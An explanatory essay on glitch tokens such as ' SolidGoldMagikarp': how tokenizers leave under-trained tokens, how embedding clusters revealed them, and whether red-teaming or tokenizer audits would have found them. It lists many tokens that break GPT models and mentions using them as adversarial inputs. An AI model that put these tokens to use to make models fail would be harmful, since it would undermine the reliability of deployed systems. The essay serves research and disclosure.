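# Glitch tokens found by exploring embeddings: would red-teaming or tokenizer audits have found them, and how soon?

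## Tokens, embeddings and how a token goes untrained

A glitch token is a piece of text that reliably makes a language model misbehave, most often by failing to repeat it. Before a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The model treats each token as one symbol from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Developers usually settle that list before they train the model. Sometimes it contains tokens that rarely appear in the training text, and most glitch tokens are under-trained in this way.

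The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user (the leading space is part of the token). Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found it in January 2023 while studying how OpenAI's GPT models arrange tokens in embedding space, not while looking for ways to attack a model. The fault has persisted in later models, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Red-teaming or a tokenizer audit might have found the same strings anyway. How likely that was, and how soon, depends largely on what kind of fault this is and which parts of it are visible from outside the model.

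### How a username becomes a token

Most modern tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters, or single bytes in current systems, and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample, and counts again. The developer decides beforehand how many merges to run.

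A tiny sample from a web forum might contain the username "karp" 9 times, "car" 5 times, "tap" 4 times and "harp" twice. The pair "ar" occurs 16 times (9 + 5 + 2), more than any other pair of adjacent letters, so it becomes the first new token.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + r | 16 | ar | k·ar·p, c·ar, t·a·p, h·ar·p |
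| 2 | ar + p | 11 | arp | k·arp, c·ar, t·a·p, h·arp |
| 3 | k + arp | 9 | karp | karp, c·ar, t·a·p, h·arp |

After three merges, the username is a single token, while the ordinary English word "car" still takes two, because merges depend only on how often pairs of tokens occur. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) stresses that the standard procedure never removes a token once it has been added to the vocabulary.

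Now suppose the developer trains the model on different text, in which "car", "tap", "hat" and "rack" occur fifty times each, "harp" occurs once and the username never occurs. The model gets some training on every single-letter token and plenty on "ar". The token "arp" occurs once and "karp" never. Both stay in the vocabulary, so the model must still have a set of numbers for each.

Real vocabularies work the same way on a larger scale. *Pruned BPE* (2026) describes a byte-level tokenizer as containing the 256 possible bytes, a few reserved markers and one token for every merge. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 tokens: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

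### The counting forum

Members of the Reddit forum r/counting count upwards by ones, one number per post, and the most active have posted tens of thousands of times or more. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow (2023) traced several glitch tokens to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of its most prolific members, including Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123. The last username appears in the vocabulary as " davidjl" because GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before it merges anything. According to the software developer Simon Willison, davidjl123 topped the forum's ranking with 163,477 posts.

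It is less clear which text made the names common enough to become tokens. A chart that lists each name once could not have done it, so the tokenizer's sample held either many copies of the chart or the posts themselves, each with its author's name attached. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not released the sample, but the other glitch tokens support it. Watkins and Rumbelow found sources for them in log files from the game Minecraft, a saved game from Kerbal Space Program, the code behind a shopping site, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. All of these are repetitive, and a developer who wanted good prose for training would have had reason to leave most of them out.

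When a project has published its tokenizer's sample, researchers can check a token's origin directly instead of inferring it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a survey of under-trained tokens in open models, did this for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. Several under-trained tokens came from one document that repeated a long nonsense string to show how long a Java variable name can be. A single file of solutions to a word game produced several more, in Swiss German.

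There is also some direct evidence that glitch tokens were absent from training. *Glitch Token Catalog*, a post on the forum LessWrong, searched for each suspicious token in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Of the archive's 20,610 files, "EngineDebug" appeared in 3, "catentry" in 4, and "EStreamFrame" and "assetsadobe" in none. There are exceptions, such as ".[", which was on the list of glitch tokens but appeared in 20,604 of the files. The post suggests that what matters is how often a token helps the model predict the words that follow, not how often it occurs. That may be right, but since ".[" is so common, the list may also have included it wrongly.

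Better evidence comes from models that share a tokenizer but differ in their training data. Land and Bartolo tested the 2 per cent of each vocabulary that looked least trained, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it less than a 1 per cent chance when prompted to repeat it. GPT-NeoX, an open model whose tokenizer came from the same collection of text as its training data, had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993 tested. OLMo v1.7, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on other data, had 178. The largest GPT-2 had 67 out of 999, while GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 out of 999. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in other ways, so the figures do not fully isolate the cause, but the largest cause seems to be a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's text.

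### An untrained token at the input

The model first looks up each input token in a table that has one row of numbers per token. This row is the token's embedding, and the model passes it to its later layers. The rows are random at the start of training. Each time a token occurs in the training text, the training procedure adjusts its row a little, and over many occurrences the row comes to reflect how people use the token.

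If the token never occurs, nothing in the text moves its row. It stays near its random starting value or, under a common setting called weight decay, shrinks towards zero. Weight decay multiplies the numbers at each step by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99999, about 5 per cent of a row's original length would remain after 300,000 steps. (Not every model does this. Land and Bartolo note that the code behind GPT-NeoX applied the decay only to rows in use, so its untrained rows did not go to zero.)

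Either way, the later layers receive a vector that carries no learned meaning, and the resulting output can look bizarre. In the examples that Willison collected, GPT-4 gave "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when asked to repeat " davidjl". The letters are close enough to suggest that some information about the spelling reached the later layers, so "under-trained" is usually a safer word than "untrained".

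### An untrained token at the output

At the output end, the model's layers produce a final vector, h, which is used to choose the next token. A second table, the unembedding, holds one vector w_i for each token i. The score of token i is the dot product h·w_i, calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities p_i that sum to 1, with higher scores getting higher probabilities.

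Training still changes the output vector w_i of a token that never occurs. In the simplest form of training, each step changes w_i by −η(p_i − y_i)h, where η is a small step size and y_i is 1 if token i was the correct next token and 0 if it was not. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0, so every step moves w_i slightly in the direction opposite to h. These changes are similar for all such tokens, and Land and Bartolo expect their output vectors to end up pointing in a common direction that gives them strongly negative scores. The output vector has therefore had a great deal of training, all of it towards the token never being chosen, while the input vector has had almost none.

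The position of a token's vector can prevent the token from ever getting the highest score. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all; on a flat surface, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that a word whose vector lies inside the hull of all the word vectors always scores below at least one word on its boundary.

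A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose three tokens have the output vectors A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2) and C = (−1, −2), which form a triangle, and a fourth has the vector D = (0.5, 0.2), which lies inside it.

| h | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | 2 | −0.2 | −1.8 | 0.58 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | −0.2 |

In the first row h points exactly at D, and A still wins. No other h does better. D is a weighted average of the corners, 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C, and so for every h its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

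h·D = 0.5(h·A) + 0.3(h·B) + 0.2(h·C).

An average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. Making h longer only widens the gap. When h is (10, 4), A scores 20 and D scores 5.8. If D moved to (1.5, 1), outside the triangle, then with h at (1, 1) D would win, scoring 2.5 to A's 2.

A model that always picks the top-scoring token can therefore never produce a token inside the hull. It may still spell the same string with smaller tokens, which the vocabulary usually contains. A model that samples tokens according to their probabilities can also occasionally produce the token itself.

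It is unclear how far this explains real glitch tokens. Demeter and colleagues worked with small models whose vectors had 50 to 200 dimensions, and the effect weakened as the dimensions grew, because fewer vectors were enclosed by the others. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test for tokens that can never be a model's top prediction and ran it on models in practical use. They found none in 7 language models but some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare and noisy entries.

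Some models also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. If D has a bias of 0.5 and the other tokens have none, D scores highest whenever h is close to zero. As Demeter and colleagues point out, there is still a bound, but it is looser by a constant factor, which can be enough to let a token like D score highest. GPT-J has such biases, so the version of the proof without them does not apply to it.

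A token outside the hull can also be out of reach. A fifth token at E = (−3, 0), well outside the triangle, would win if h were (−1, 0). But if every h the model produces has a positive first number, A always beats E. This fits Land and Bartolo's description of vectors pushed away from the model's typical outputs, and it probably accounts for more real cases than the hull does.

### Shared and separate weights

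GPT-2 uses the same vector to represent a token at the input and to score it at the output, an arrangement called tied embeddings. When training pushes on a token's output vector, it therefore changes the input vector too. Tokens absent from the training data move away from their random starting points, and because they all get similar pushes, their vectors tend to become alike. The model then receives nearly the same input vector for quite different strings.

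GPT-J has separate tables for input and output embeddings. Training updates the output vectors of tokens absent from the training data, but their input rows stay small or near their starting values. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for unusually short input rows in models with separate tables. In models with a shared table, they looked for vectors that point in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

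Under-trained tokens can stand out in the embeddings of both kinds of model. A cluster in GPT-2 mostly reflects the training updates its tokens received at the output, while a cluster in GPT-J's input table reflects a lack of updates at the input. An explanation based on one model may therefore not apply to the other.

### Leftovers of longer merges

Some glitch tokens are fragments of common words rather than usernames or log entries. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains " practition", a fragment of "practitioner". A rival account attributes such tokens to the merging procedure alone. BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, which it keeps in the vocabulary. *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming* gives the example of "Kentucky", formed from "Kentuc" and "ky". Once the whole word has its own token, "Kentuc" is almost never used. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) calls these intermediate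 pieces by an established name, "junk" tokens.

The toy example has one such leftover, "arp". It occurred 11 times in the forum sample when BPE created it, but after the third merge only the two occurrences in "harp" were left. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ratio, here 2 out of 11, to find leftovers in six widely used tokenizers. It adds a second test to avoid counting word roots and prefixes that combine freely with many neighbours. By its count, leftovers such as " includ" and " delet" make up between 4 per cent (BLOOM) and 10 per cent (Gemma 3) of the English tokens.

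The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both describe a token that rarely appears in the model's training data, and Sun and colleagues themselves describe leftovers as under-trained. The accounts differ on what would fix the problem. Building the tokenizer on the model's own training text removes the mismatch, but "Kentuc" will still be rare in that text. GPT-NeoX comes close to a test of this because its tokenizer and training data did match. The few tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed there include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which look like pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit".

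Leftovers do not explain every glitch token either. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a complete username, not a step towards anything longer. Both explanations apply to some groups of related tokens. " TheNitromeFan" is in the vocabulary because of the counting forum, and " TheNitrome" is there because BPE built it as a step towards the full username. Most leftovers also do little harm. When Sun and colleagues misspelled words in test questions to force rare fragments into the input, one mid-sized model's accuracy fell by less than two points.

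Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that produce them, so that the model would receive the same strings in smaller pieces. This fixed 37 per cent of the glitch tokens in one model and 41 per cent in another, which is good evidence that the token, rather than the string, caused those failures. But it also broke tokens that had worked. "rastructure" is a glitch token and a step in forming "Infrastructure". Without that step, the model received "Infrastructure" in three pieces and failed on it. The total number of failures went up, so a developer who notices glitch tokens may have a reason to leave them in.

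### What would count as finding the fault

A full discovery of glitch tokens is a public account that connects the strings, the model's failure on them and a plausible cause; anything less is a sighting. OpenAI published GPT-2's vocabulary in 2019, and from then on anyone could find " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the list, but they would have had no reason to think that a model would fail on it. Someone who watched a chatbot turn a username into a different word had seen the failure, but could easily attribute it to the general unreliability of chatbots. An engineer who knew that BPE leaves leftover tokens in the vocabulary knew a plausible cause, but hadn't seen the failure it would explain.

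Research on glitch tokens can start from the strings, the failures they trigger or the cause. Embedding exploration studies how a model's embeddings lie in space, with no particular failure or threat in mind. It tends to turn up the strings because under-trained vectors can cluster, but the explorer finds the failure only by then asking the model about them. Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, by hand or by automated search. It starts from failures of that kind, and a garbled username isn't one. An automated search can also find a glitch token and use it in an attack without anyone asking why it works. A tokenizer audit systematically checks a vocabulary for faulty or exploitable entries. It should find the strings and often the cause, but it finds the failure only if the auditor also runs the model, for instance in a vocabulary sweep,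 which puts every token into the same prompt, usually a request to repeat it.

The question is whether red-teamers or tokenizer auditors would have publicly connected the strings to the failure and its cause without the January 2023 result, and how many months or years later.

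## The January 2023 discovery, step by step

The discovery started with a tool for finding prompts. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes a method that takes a chosen output and finds an input likely to produce it. Rumbelow and Watkins built the tool over about two months at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They published the method on LessWrong on 5 February 2023, along with the glitch tokens they had found while building it.

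### Working backwards from an output

They took the idea from work on image classifiers. To find out what a classifier has learned about goldfish, a researcher can start from random pixels and adjust them step by step to raise the "goldfish" score. If the final picture shows only water, the classifier has probably learned to recognise water and will label any pond a goldfish.

Pixels can change by small amounts. Tokens can't, because there is nothing halfway between one token and the next, so the method adjusts the embeddings of the prompt instead. Most points in embedding space belong to no token, however, and an unrestricted search would end somewhere that nobody could type. Rumbelow explained in a comment how they restricted it. They held each embedding at length 1 and penalised its distance from the nearest real token. For a prompt with embeddings e_1 to e_n and a target output t, the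 search looks roughly for the smallest value of

−log p(t | e_1, …, e_n) + λ(d_1 + … + d_n).

Here p is the probability the model gives to t after that prompt, d_i is the distance from e_i to the nearest token's embedding, and λ sets the weight of the distances.

This kind of search improves on its starting point, so where it starts matters. Rumbelow's comment mentions two kinds of starting point, points close to the target output and the centres of token clusters, and the clusters led to the discovery of the glitch tokens.

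### The same strings in cluster after cluster

Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings into clusters with a standard algorithm called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres at random, assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Different random starts produced many of the same clusters, which tended to group words with related meanings. This was encouraging for the prompt tool, which can only work if neighbouring embeddings have something in common.

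The centre of a cluster is an average and seldom coincides with any token, so to see whether a cluster made sense, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. In a cluster of place names, one would expect a place name, but over many runs they kept getting the same few strings, which had nothing to do with the clusters: control characters, " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp", "cloneembedreportprint". The token nearest to a cluster's centre usually didn't belong to that cluster.

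They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, which would place them nearest to the origin, the point where every number is zero. They then guessed, correctly, that many of them lay nearest to the centroid, the average position of all the embeddings.

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), published the next day, gives distances that help to explain why a few central tokens kept turning up. In GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, the average token is 3.39 from the centroid and " externalToEVA" is 1.53 from it. If a cluster's centre is 2 from the centroid and its members are at the average distance, then by Pythagoras' theorem a typical member is √(3.39² − 2²) = 2.74 from the cluster's centre. Unrelated directions in GPT2-small's 768 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a token 1.53 from the centroid in an unrelated direction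 is about √(1.53² + 2²) = 2.52 from the same cluster centre, which is closer than the typical member.

The same is true for any cluster whose centre is less than about 2.1 from the centroid. Although a token can belong to only one cluster, it can be the nearest token to the centres of many. A reader of the second post pointed out that this is a known effect in high-dimensional data called hubness, in which a few points are the nearest neighbours of many others.

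### Near the centroid, except in GPT2-xl

| Model | Nearest token to the centroid | Average distance | Farthest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | " externalToEVA", 1.53 | 3.39 | "SPONSORED", 5.57 |
| GPT-J | " attRot", 0.06 | 1.00 | a fragment of a character, 1.31 |
| GPT2-xl | "'re", 1.10 | 1.84 | "rawdownload", 3.34 |

The pattern is clearest in GPT-J. The 28 tokens closest to the centroid all lie between 0.062 and 0.064 from it. Thirteen are single bytes that do not print as characters, and the other fifteen are strings such as "EStreamFrame", " Adinida" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is the fifth closest.

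GPT-J also shows why length was the wrong measure. *Mapping the semantic void*, a post from December 2023, reports that GPT-J's embeddings lie in a narrow band around the origin, with an average length of about 2. For any set of points, the average squared length equals the squared length of the centroid plus the average squared distance from the centroid. The average distance from the centroid is about 1, so the centroid's squared length is about 2² − 1² = 3, which puts it about 1.7 from the origin. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.06 from the centroid, so its length must also be about 1.7, not much shorter than an ordinary token's. Its distance from the centroid, however, is about a sixteenth of the average.

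This does not quite fit the simplest account of under-training, in which an unused row stays near its random starting point or shrinks to zero. These rows are clustered well away from zero, as they would be if something had added the same offset to every row. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected a lack of training but admitted they had no good argument for why it would leave the tokens near the centroid.

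In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the arrangement is reversed. The tokens nearest to the centroid, such as "'re", " It", "'m" and " That", are among the most ordinary in English. The glitch tokens, including " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome", are among the farthest from it, along with "rawdownload" and many control characters. Anyone who checked GPT2-xl's clusters by looking up the token nearest to each centre would probably have seen everyday words and not investigated further.

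They might still have found the strings by reading through whole clusters, because the odd tokens tended to gather in a few clusters of their own. The twenty tokens farthest from the centroid in GPT2-xl all lie between 3.32 and 3.34 from it, which is consistent with this clustering. But someone would have had to read lists of tokens patiently, whereas in GPT2-small the same few strings kept coming up without anyone looking for them.

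These posts contain no firm explanation for the reversal. Both GPT-2 models use one table for input and output, so sharing weights can't explain it. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models might have started from different random values, and they wanted to examine copies saved during training.

Even in GPT2-small, the centroid was an imperfect guide to glitch tokens. Four of the twenty tokens farthest from it ("soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable") are also on the list of glitch tokens. The geometry made two people curious about some strings, but it could not have given them a complete list.

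### From a web search to ChatGPT

Rumbelow and Watkins searched the web for the origin of the strings and found nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

Nobody could have predicted this failure from the geometry of the embeddings. Adam Scherlis had explored the same GPT-2 embeddings in 2021, but Rumbelow and Watkins described the failure as previously undocumented. The discovery was also partly luck, because if the search engine had led them straight to the counting forum, they might have had their answer and never typed the string into a chatbot.

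They were also inspecting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J while prompting OpenAI's newer models, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings. An oddity in GPT-2's embeddings was worth testing on the newer models only because OpenAI had kept the same vocabulary for GPT-3.

ChatGPT was poorly suited to further tests because it changed from day to day and users could not control its settings. The pair moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which they assumed would be the best at such a simple task. The model was easy to overlook, since users had to click "Show more models" to find it in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the top-scoring token instead of sampling. Then they wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string, which differed only in word order, politeness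 and quotation marks.

Many of the strings came back as something else entirely.

| Token | One output from davinci-instruct-beta |
|---|---|
| " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| " guiIcon" | "idiosyncrasy" |
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |
| "MpServer" | "We are not amused." |
| "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| " strutConnector" | "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" |

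"SpaceEngineers" is itself a glitch token, and the model often produced one glitch token when the prompt contained another. Other outputs were evasions, such as "I can't hear you." The most quoted output was a response to " petertodd", in which the model spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness.

Such outputs are easy to over-interpret. Rumbelow and Watkins picked them from many thousands, and estimated that about 15 per cent of the total contained " newcom", a harmless piece of "newcomer" that nobody had asked for. Under their post, one reader described giving another GPT-3 model a list of glitch tokens, calling it a coded language, and asking how the language's inventor might describe itself. The model described a powerful being. Given the same request without the tokens, it described a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose, so in that case, at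 least, the eerie tone came from the question.

The substitutions are better evidence because some were stable. ChatGPT returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" over many attempts. When asked for words associated with the token, text-davinci-003 (another GPT-3 model) gave "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate". Both models seem to have handled the token's input vector much like the one for "distribute".

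Journalists at Vice ran their own check in February 2023. Their article, *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, reports that ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but returned "182" for "TheNitromeFan". The error occurred even without the leading space, probably because "Nitrome" is itself a glitch token. Watkins told Vice that changing one letter, or a capital to lower case, was enough to make GPT models repeat a string properly. These comparisons suggest that the token caused the failures, since a general weakness at copying odd names would not disappear with one changed letter.

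Glitch tokens could also make the same prompt give different answers at temperature 0, where the output should never vary. For " guiActiveUn" the model produced "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding can differ slightly from one run to the next. An error in the fifth decimal place doesn't matter if the two highest-scoring tokens score 12.4 and 9.1, but it can reverse their order if they score 12.40001 and 12.40000, which then changes the context for every later token. If they were right, near-ties are common because a model that has learned nothing about its input gives several continuations almost the same score.

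### Testing the whole vocabulary

By this stage Rumbelow and Watkins had 73 suspicious tokens, found mostly by looking near the centroid. To find the rest, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A program compared the outputs with the originals, ignoring capitals and quotation marks, and cleared all but a few thousand tokens. They then gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to copy each list as accurately as it could, which reduced the number to 374.

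They sorted these by hand into 133 "truly weird" tokens, about one in 380 in the vocabulary, and 241 that were "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly the ends of familiar words. ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "ysics" into "physics". It could produce these fragments with some extra prompting, but it tended to complete the word when given a fragment alone. Many look like leftovers from longer merges.

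The procedure was quick but had gaps. A token stayed on the list only if it failed in both models, so the sweep could miss tokens that failed in only one. The boundary between the two groups was also loose, as the pair said. " Leilan" and "aterasu" were first classed as merely confused and later added to the weird list, which grew to 141 tokens. That list includes some doubtful entries, such as the common Chinese character for "sky".

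The sweep did not use the embeddings, so anyone with paid access to davinci-instruct-beta could have run it without knowing about k-means clustering. The clustering gave the researchers a reason to spend an afternoon asking a language model to repeat its own vocabulary.

### Duller failures in the open models

Rumbelow and Watkins then returned to GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models whose embeddings they had been studying. These models were not trained to follow instructions, so it was no surprise that they almost never repeated a glitch token when asked. For a fairer test, the researchers showed the model three examples of a string followed by the same string, then gave it a fourth string to copy. They tested 85 glitch tokens this way and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

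| Model | Glitch tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings look at least as strange as "EStreamFrame", but the tokenizer cuts them into short pieces that were common in the model's training data. GPT-J copied every one of them but failed on four out of five glitch tokens. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the two posts, because it has a control group and doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is bizarre.

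GPT2-xl did much better than GPT-J, although GPT-J is the bigger model. GPT2-xl is also the model in which the tokens lie far from the centroid, so the pair wondered whether being close to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, but three models are too few to tell. A commenter suggested a different reason, which is that GPT-J has separate input and output tables. Land and Bartolo's higher count of under-trained tokens in GPT-J would fit either explanation, as well as the simpler one that its training data differed.

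When the pair used the original requests on the open models, the failures were mostly bland. The models apologised or evaded, and GPT2-xl now and then announced that it was the most powerful being in the universe. The insults and the fluent non sequiturs came from davinci-instruct-beta, and the steady substitutions from ChatGPT. Both had training in following instructions, which makes a failure to repeat one word stand out. (GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-J, so size may explain part of the difference.)

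The pair could easily have missed the discovery. If they had typed " SolidGoldMagikarp" into GPT-2, the model in whose embeddings they had found it, instead of ChatGPT, they would have seen a weak model ignore a request. That is common for weak models, so they would have had little reason to write it up. A year earlier, they could not have used ChatGPT because it did not yet exist.

### How far the work was directed at a threat

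One of the three uses Rumbelow and Watkins list for the prompt tool is generating adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to make a model fail. The others are eliciting what a model knows and automating the search for good prompts. They also worked in a programme devoted to the dangers of AI. Rumbelow told Vice that she and Watkins were interested in why models behave unpredictably, especially when their developers have trained them not to. She said this after the discovery, so it is weaker evidence of what they had in mind in early January.

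The researchers ran k-means to learn whether neighbouring tokens have related meanings and to get starting points for a search. They then looked up the tokens nearest to the cluster centres to check the clusters. Neither step targeted a particular output, harmful or otherwise, and they said they were puzzled by what they saw. The part of the work in which they found the strings can fairly be called "not threat-directed".

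Undirected exploration turned up the first few dozen suspect tokens. After ChatGPT failed on one string, the researchers deliberately searched the vocabulary for more failures, which was in effect a tokenizer audit. That search produced the list of 133.

The tool also makes the discovery harder to label. Someone who built it only to attack models could have started from the same cluster centres and seen the same strings. They might not have investigated them, because an attacker whose tool is working has little reason to care that the token nearest to a cluster's centre looks strange. This is a guess about people's habits, though, and some attackers are curious.

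### The patch of February 2023

On 14 February 2023, nine days after publication, Rumbelow and Watkins updated the first post to note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. Watkins wrote in a comment that the change seemed to have happened overnight, and that the GPT-3 models in the Playground were as glitchy as before. OpenAI had not responded to Vice's questions about the tokens. Watkins had told Vice that a quick patch would not fix the underlying problem.

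The timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting to the posts, but ChatGPT's behaviour had been shifting for weeks. When the pair first tested " Smartstocks", ChatGPT returned it as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it returned "406", and by the time they published, it stalled after the opening quotation mark. Outsiders could not have distinguished a repair aimed at these tokens from a planned move to a model with a different vocabulary. If OpenAI was reacting to the posts, then without them the strings would have gone on failing in ChatGPT for longer. If the move was already planned, ordinary users had only about eleven weeks, from ChatGPT's launch to the middle of February, to stumble on " SolidGoldMagikarp" there.

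## Earlier and chance sightings of the same tokens

Adam Scherlis found some of the same tokens in GPT2-small about thirteen months before Rumbelow and Watkins did. He was working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He wrote up his notes in December 2021 and published them, mostly unedited, in 2022. The notes mention several strings that ended up on the 2023 list of glitch tokens, and they give an explanation close to the one researchers now accept. Scherlis had also prompted GPT-3 with some of the strings but reported no failure.

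### A wastebasket for tokens

Scherlis wanted to see how much he could learn about a model from a small part of its parameters. He studied GPT2-small's embedding table and some scaling factors, and left out the layers that do most of the computation. He had no failure or threat in mind, so this was purely embedding exploration.

Number 138 of the 768 numbers in each embedding stood out because many of the model's layers amplify it. It is usually high for tokens near the start of the vocabulary, which BPE created first because they were common. It is also usually high for tokens with short embeddings, and common tokens have shorter embeddings on average. Scherlis guessed that the model uses this number to store a first estimate of how common each token is.

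When Scherlis compared it with token counts from OpenWebText, a few tokens didn't fit the trend. One group was Chinese or Japanese names of dragons from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, to which Watkins and Rumbelow later traced some of their glitch tokens. Scherlis identified these names by prompting GPT-2 with the tokens and reading its output.

He first noticed the strangest tokens in an experiment he ran out of curiosity. He removed all of GPT-2's layers and kept only the embedding table. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token at the input and the output, so the remaining model gives each token v the score u·v when the input is u. If all vectors had the same length, u would always score highest and the model would repeat its input. But the lengths differ, and u·v equals |u||v|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. The model therefore returns v instead of u whenever |v|cos θ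 is greater than |u|.

Suppose u has length 3 and v has length 4. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, u scores 9 and v scores 10.8, so the model returns the wrong token. If the cosine is 0.7, v scores only 8.4 and the model repeats u correctly.

Almost every token passed. Many of the failures were harmless, such as a word returned without its leading space. Others were unprintable bytes and strings that looked like web code. In many of these cases, the wrong answer was "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". Its vector was among the twenty longest in the vocabulary and had one of the five lowest values in dimension 138, both of which suggested that the token was very rare.

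Scherlis had in effect tested whether GPT-2 with its layers removed could repeat each token in its vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins later tested the same thing on a complete model. Scherlis's test couldn't show that the complete GPT-2 would fail, since GPT-2 wasn't trained to work without its layers, but it took very little compute. After the 2023 post came out, a reader ran a close variant of his test on GPT2-small in a few lines of code and found very similar tokens.

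Many of the shorter vectors in the failing pairs had almost the same length and similar, low values of number 138, so they formed a tight clump on a plot of the two measures. They may have stood out because their length suggested common tokens while number 138 suggested rare ones. Scherlis thought this spot was a sort of wastebasket for tokens that occur in machine-readable files but are useless to the model.

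He suggested that these tokens were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in WebText, the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The tokenizer's sample might have contained too many pages from a few websites, such as those of the Nature Conservancy and David's Bridal, a chain of wedding-dress shops. Land and Bartolo's comparisons later supported essentially the same explanation, a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text.

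### The prompt he didn't try

When Scherlis prompted GPT-3's davinci model with "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", it wrote lines that appear in the source code of David's Bridal product pages, with product numbers and colour options. One bridesmaid's dress in teal blue came up especially often. Given "natureconservancy", the model wrote a working web address for an image on the charity's site. The address also contained "assetsadobe". All three strings are on the list of glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins published in 2023.

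These results counted against his explanation, because a model shouldn't be able to continue a string with a working web address if it never saw that string in training. Scherlis acknowledged the problem and suggested that GPT-3, as a bigger model, had the capacity to learn very obscure tokens. So the little he had seen of GPT-3's behaviour gave him no reason to expect a failure.

Both findings can be true, because continuing a string and repeating it are different tasks. To continue "natureconservancy", a model only needs some association between the token and the text that usually follows it. To repeat it, the model must identify the exact token, then either give it the highest score or spell it out. A model might learn to continue the string from a few hundred product pages without learning to repeat it, since web pages seldom contain a rare string twice in a row.

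Davinci was a base model, trained only to continue text, but this probably doesn't explain why Scherlis saw no failure. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023) reports that base models also behave oddly when prompted with glitch tokens, in ways that correlate with the behaviour of their instruction-trained versions. Davinci might well have failed if Scherlis had asked it to repeat a string. OpenAI had given some customers early instruction-following models by 2021, so the experiment was possible before ChatGPT.

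GPT2-small, the model he was studying, would have been less useful because it follows requests so poorly that he would have learned little from a wrong answer.

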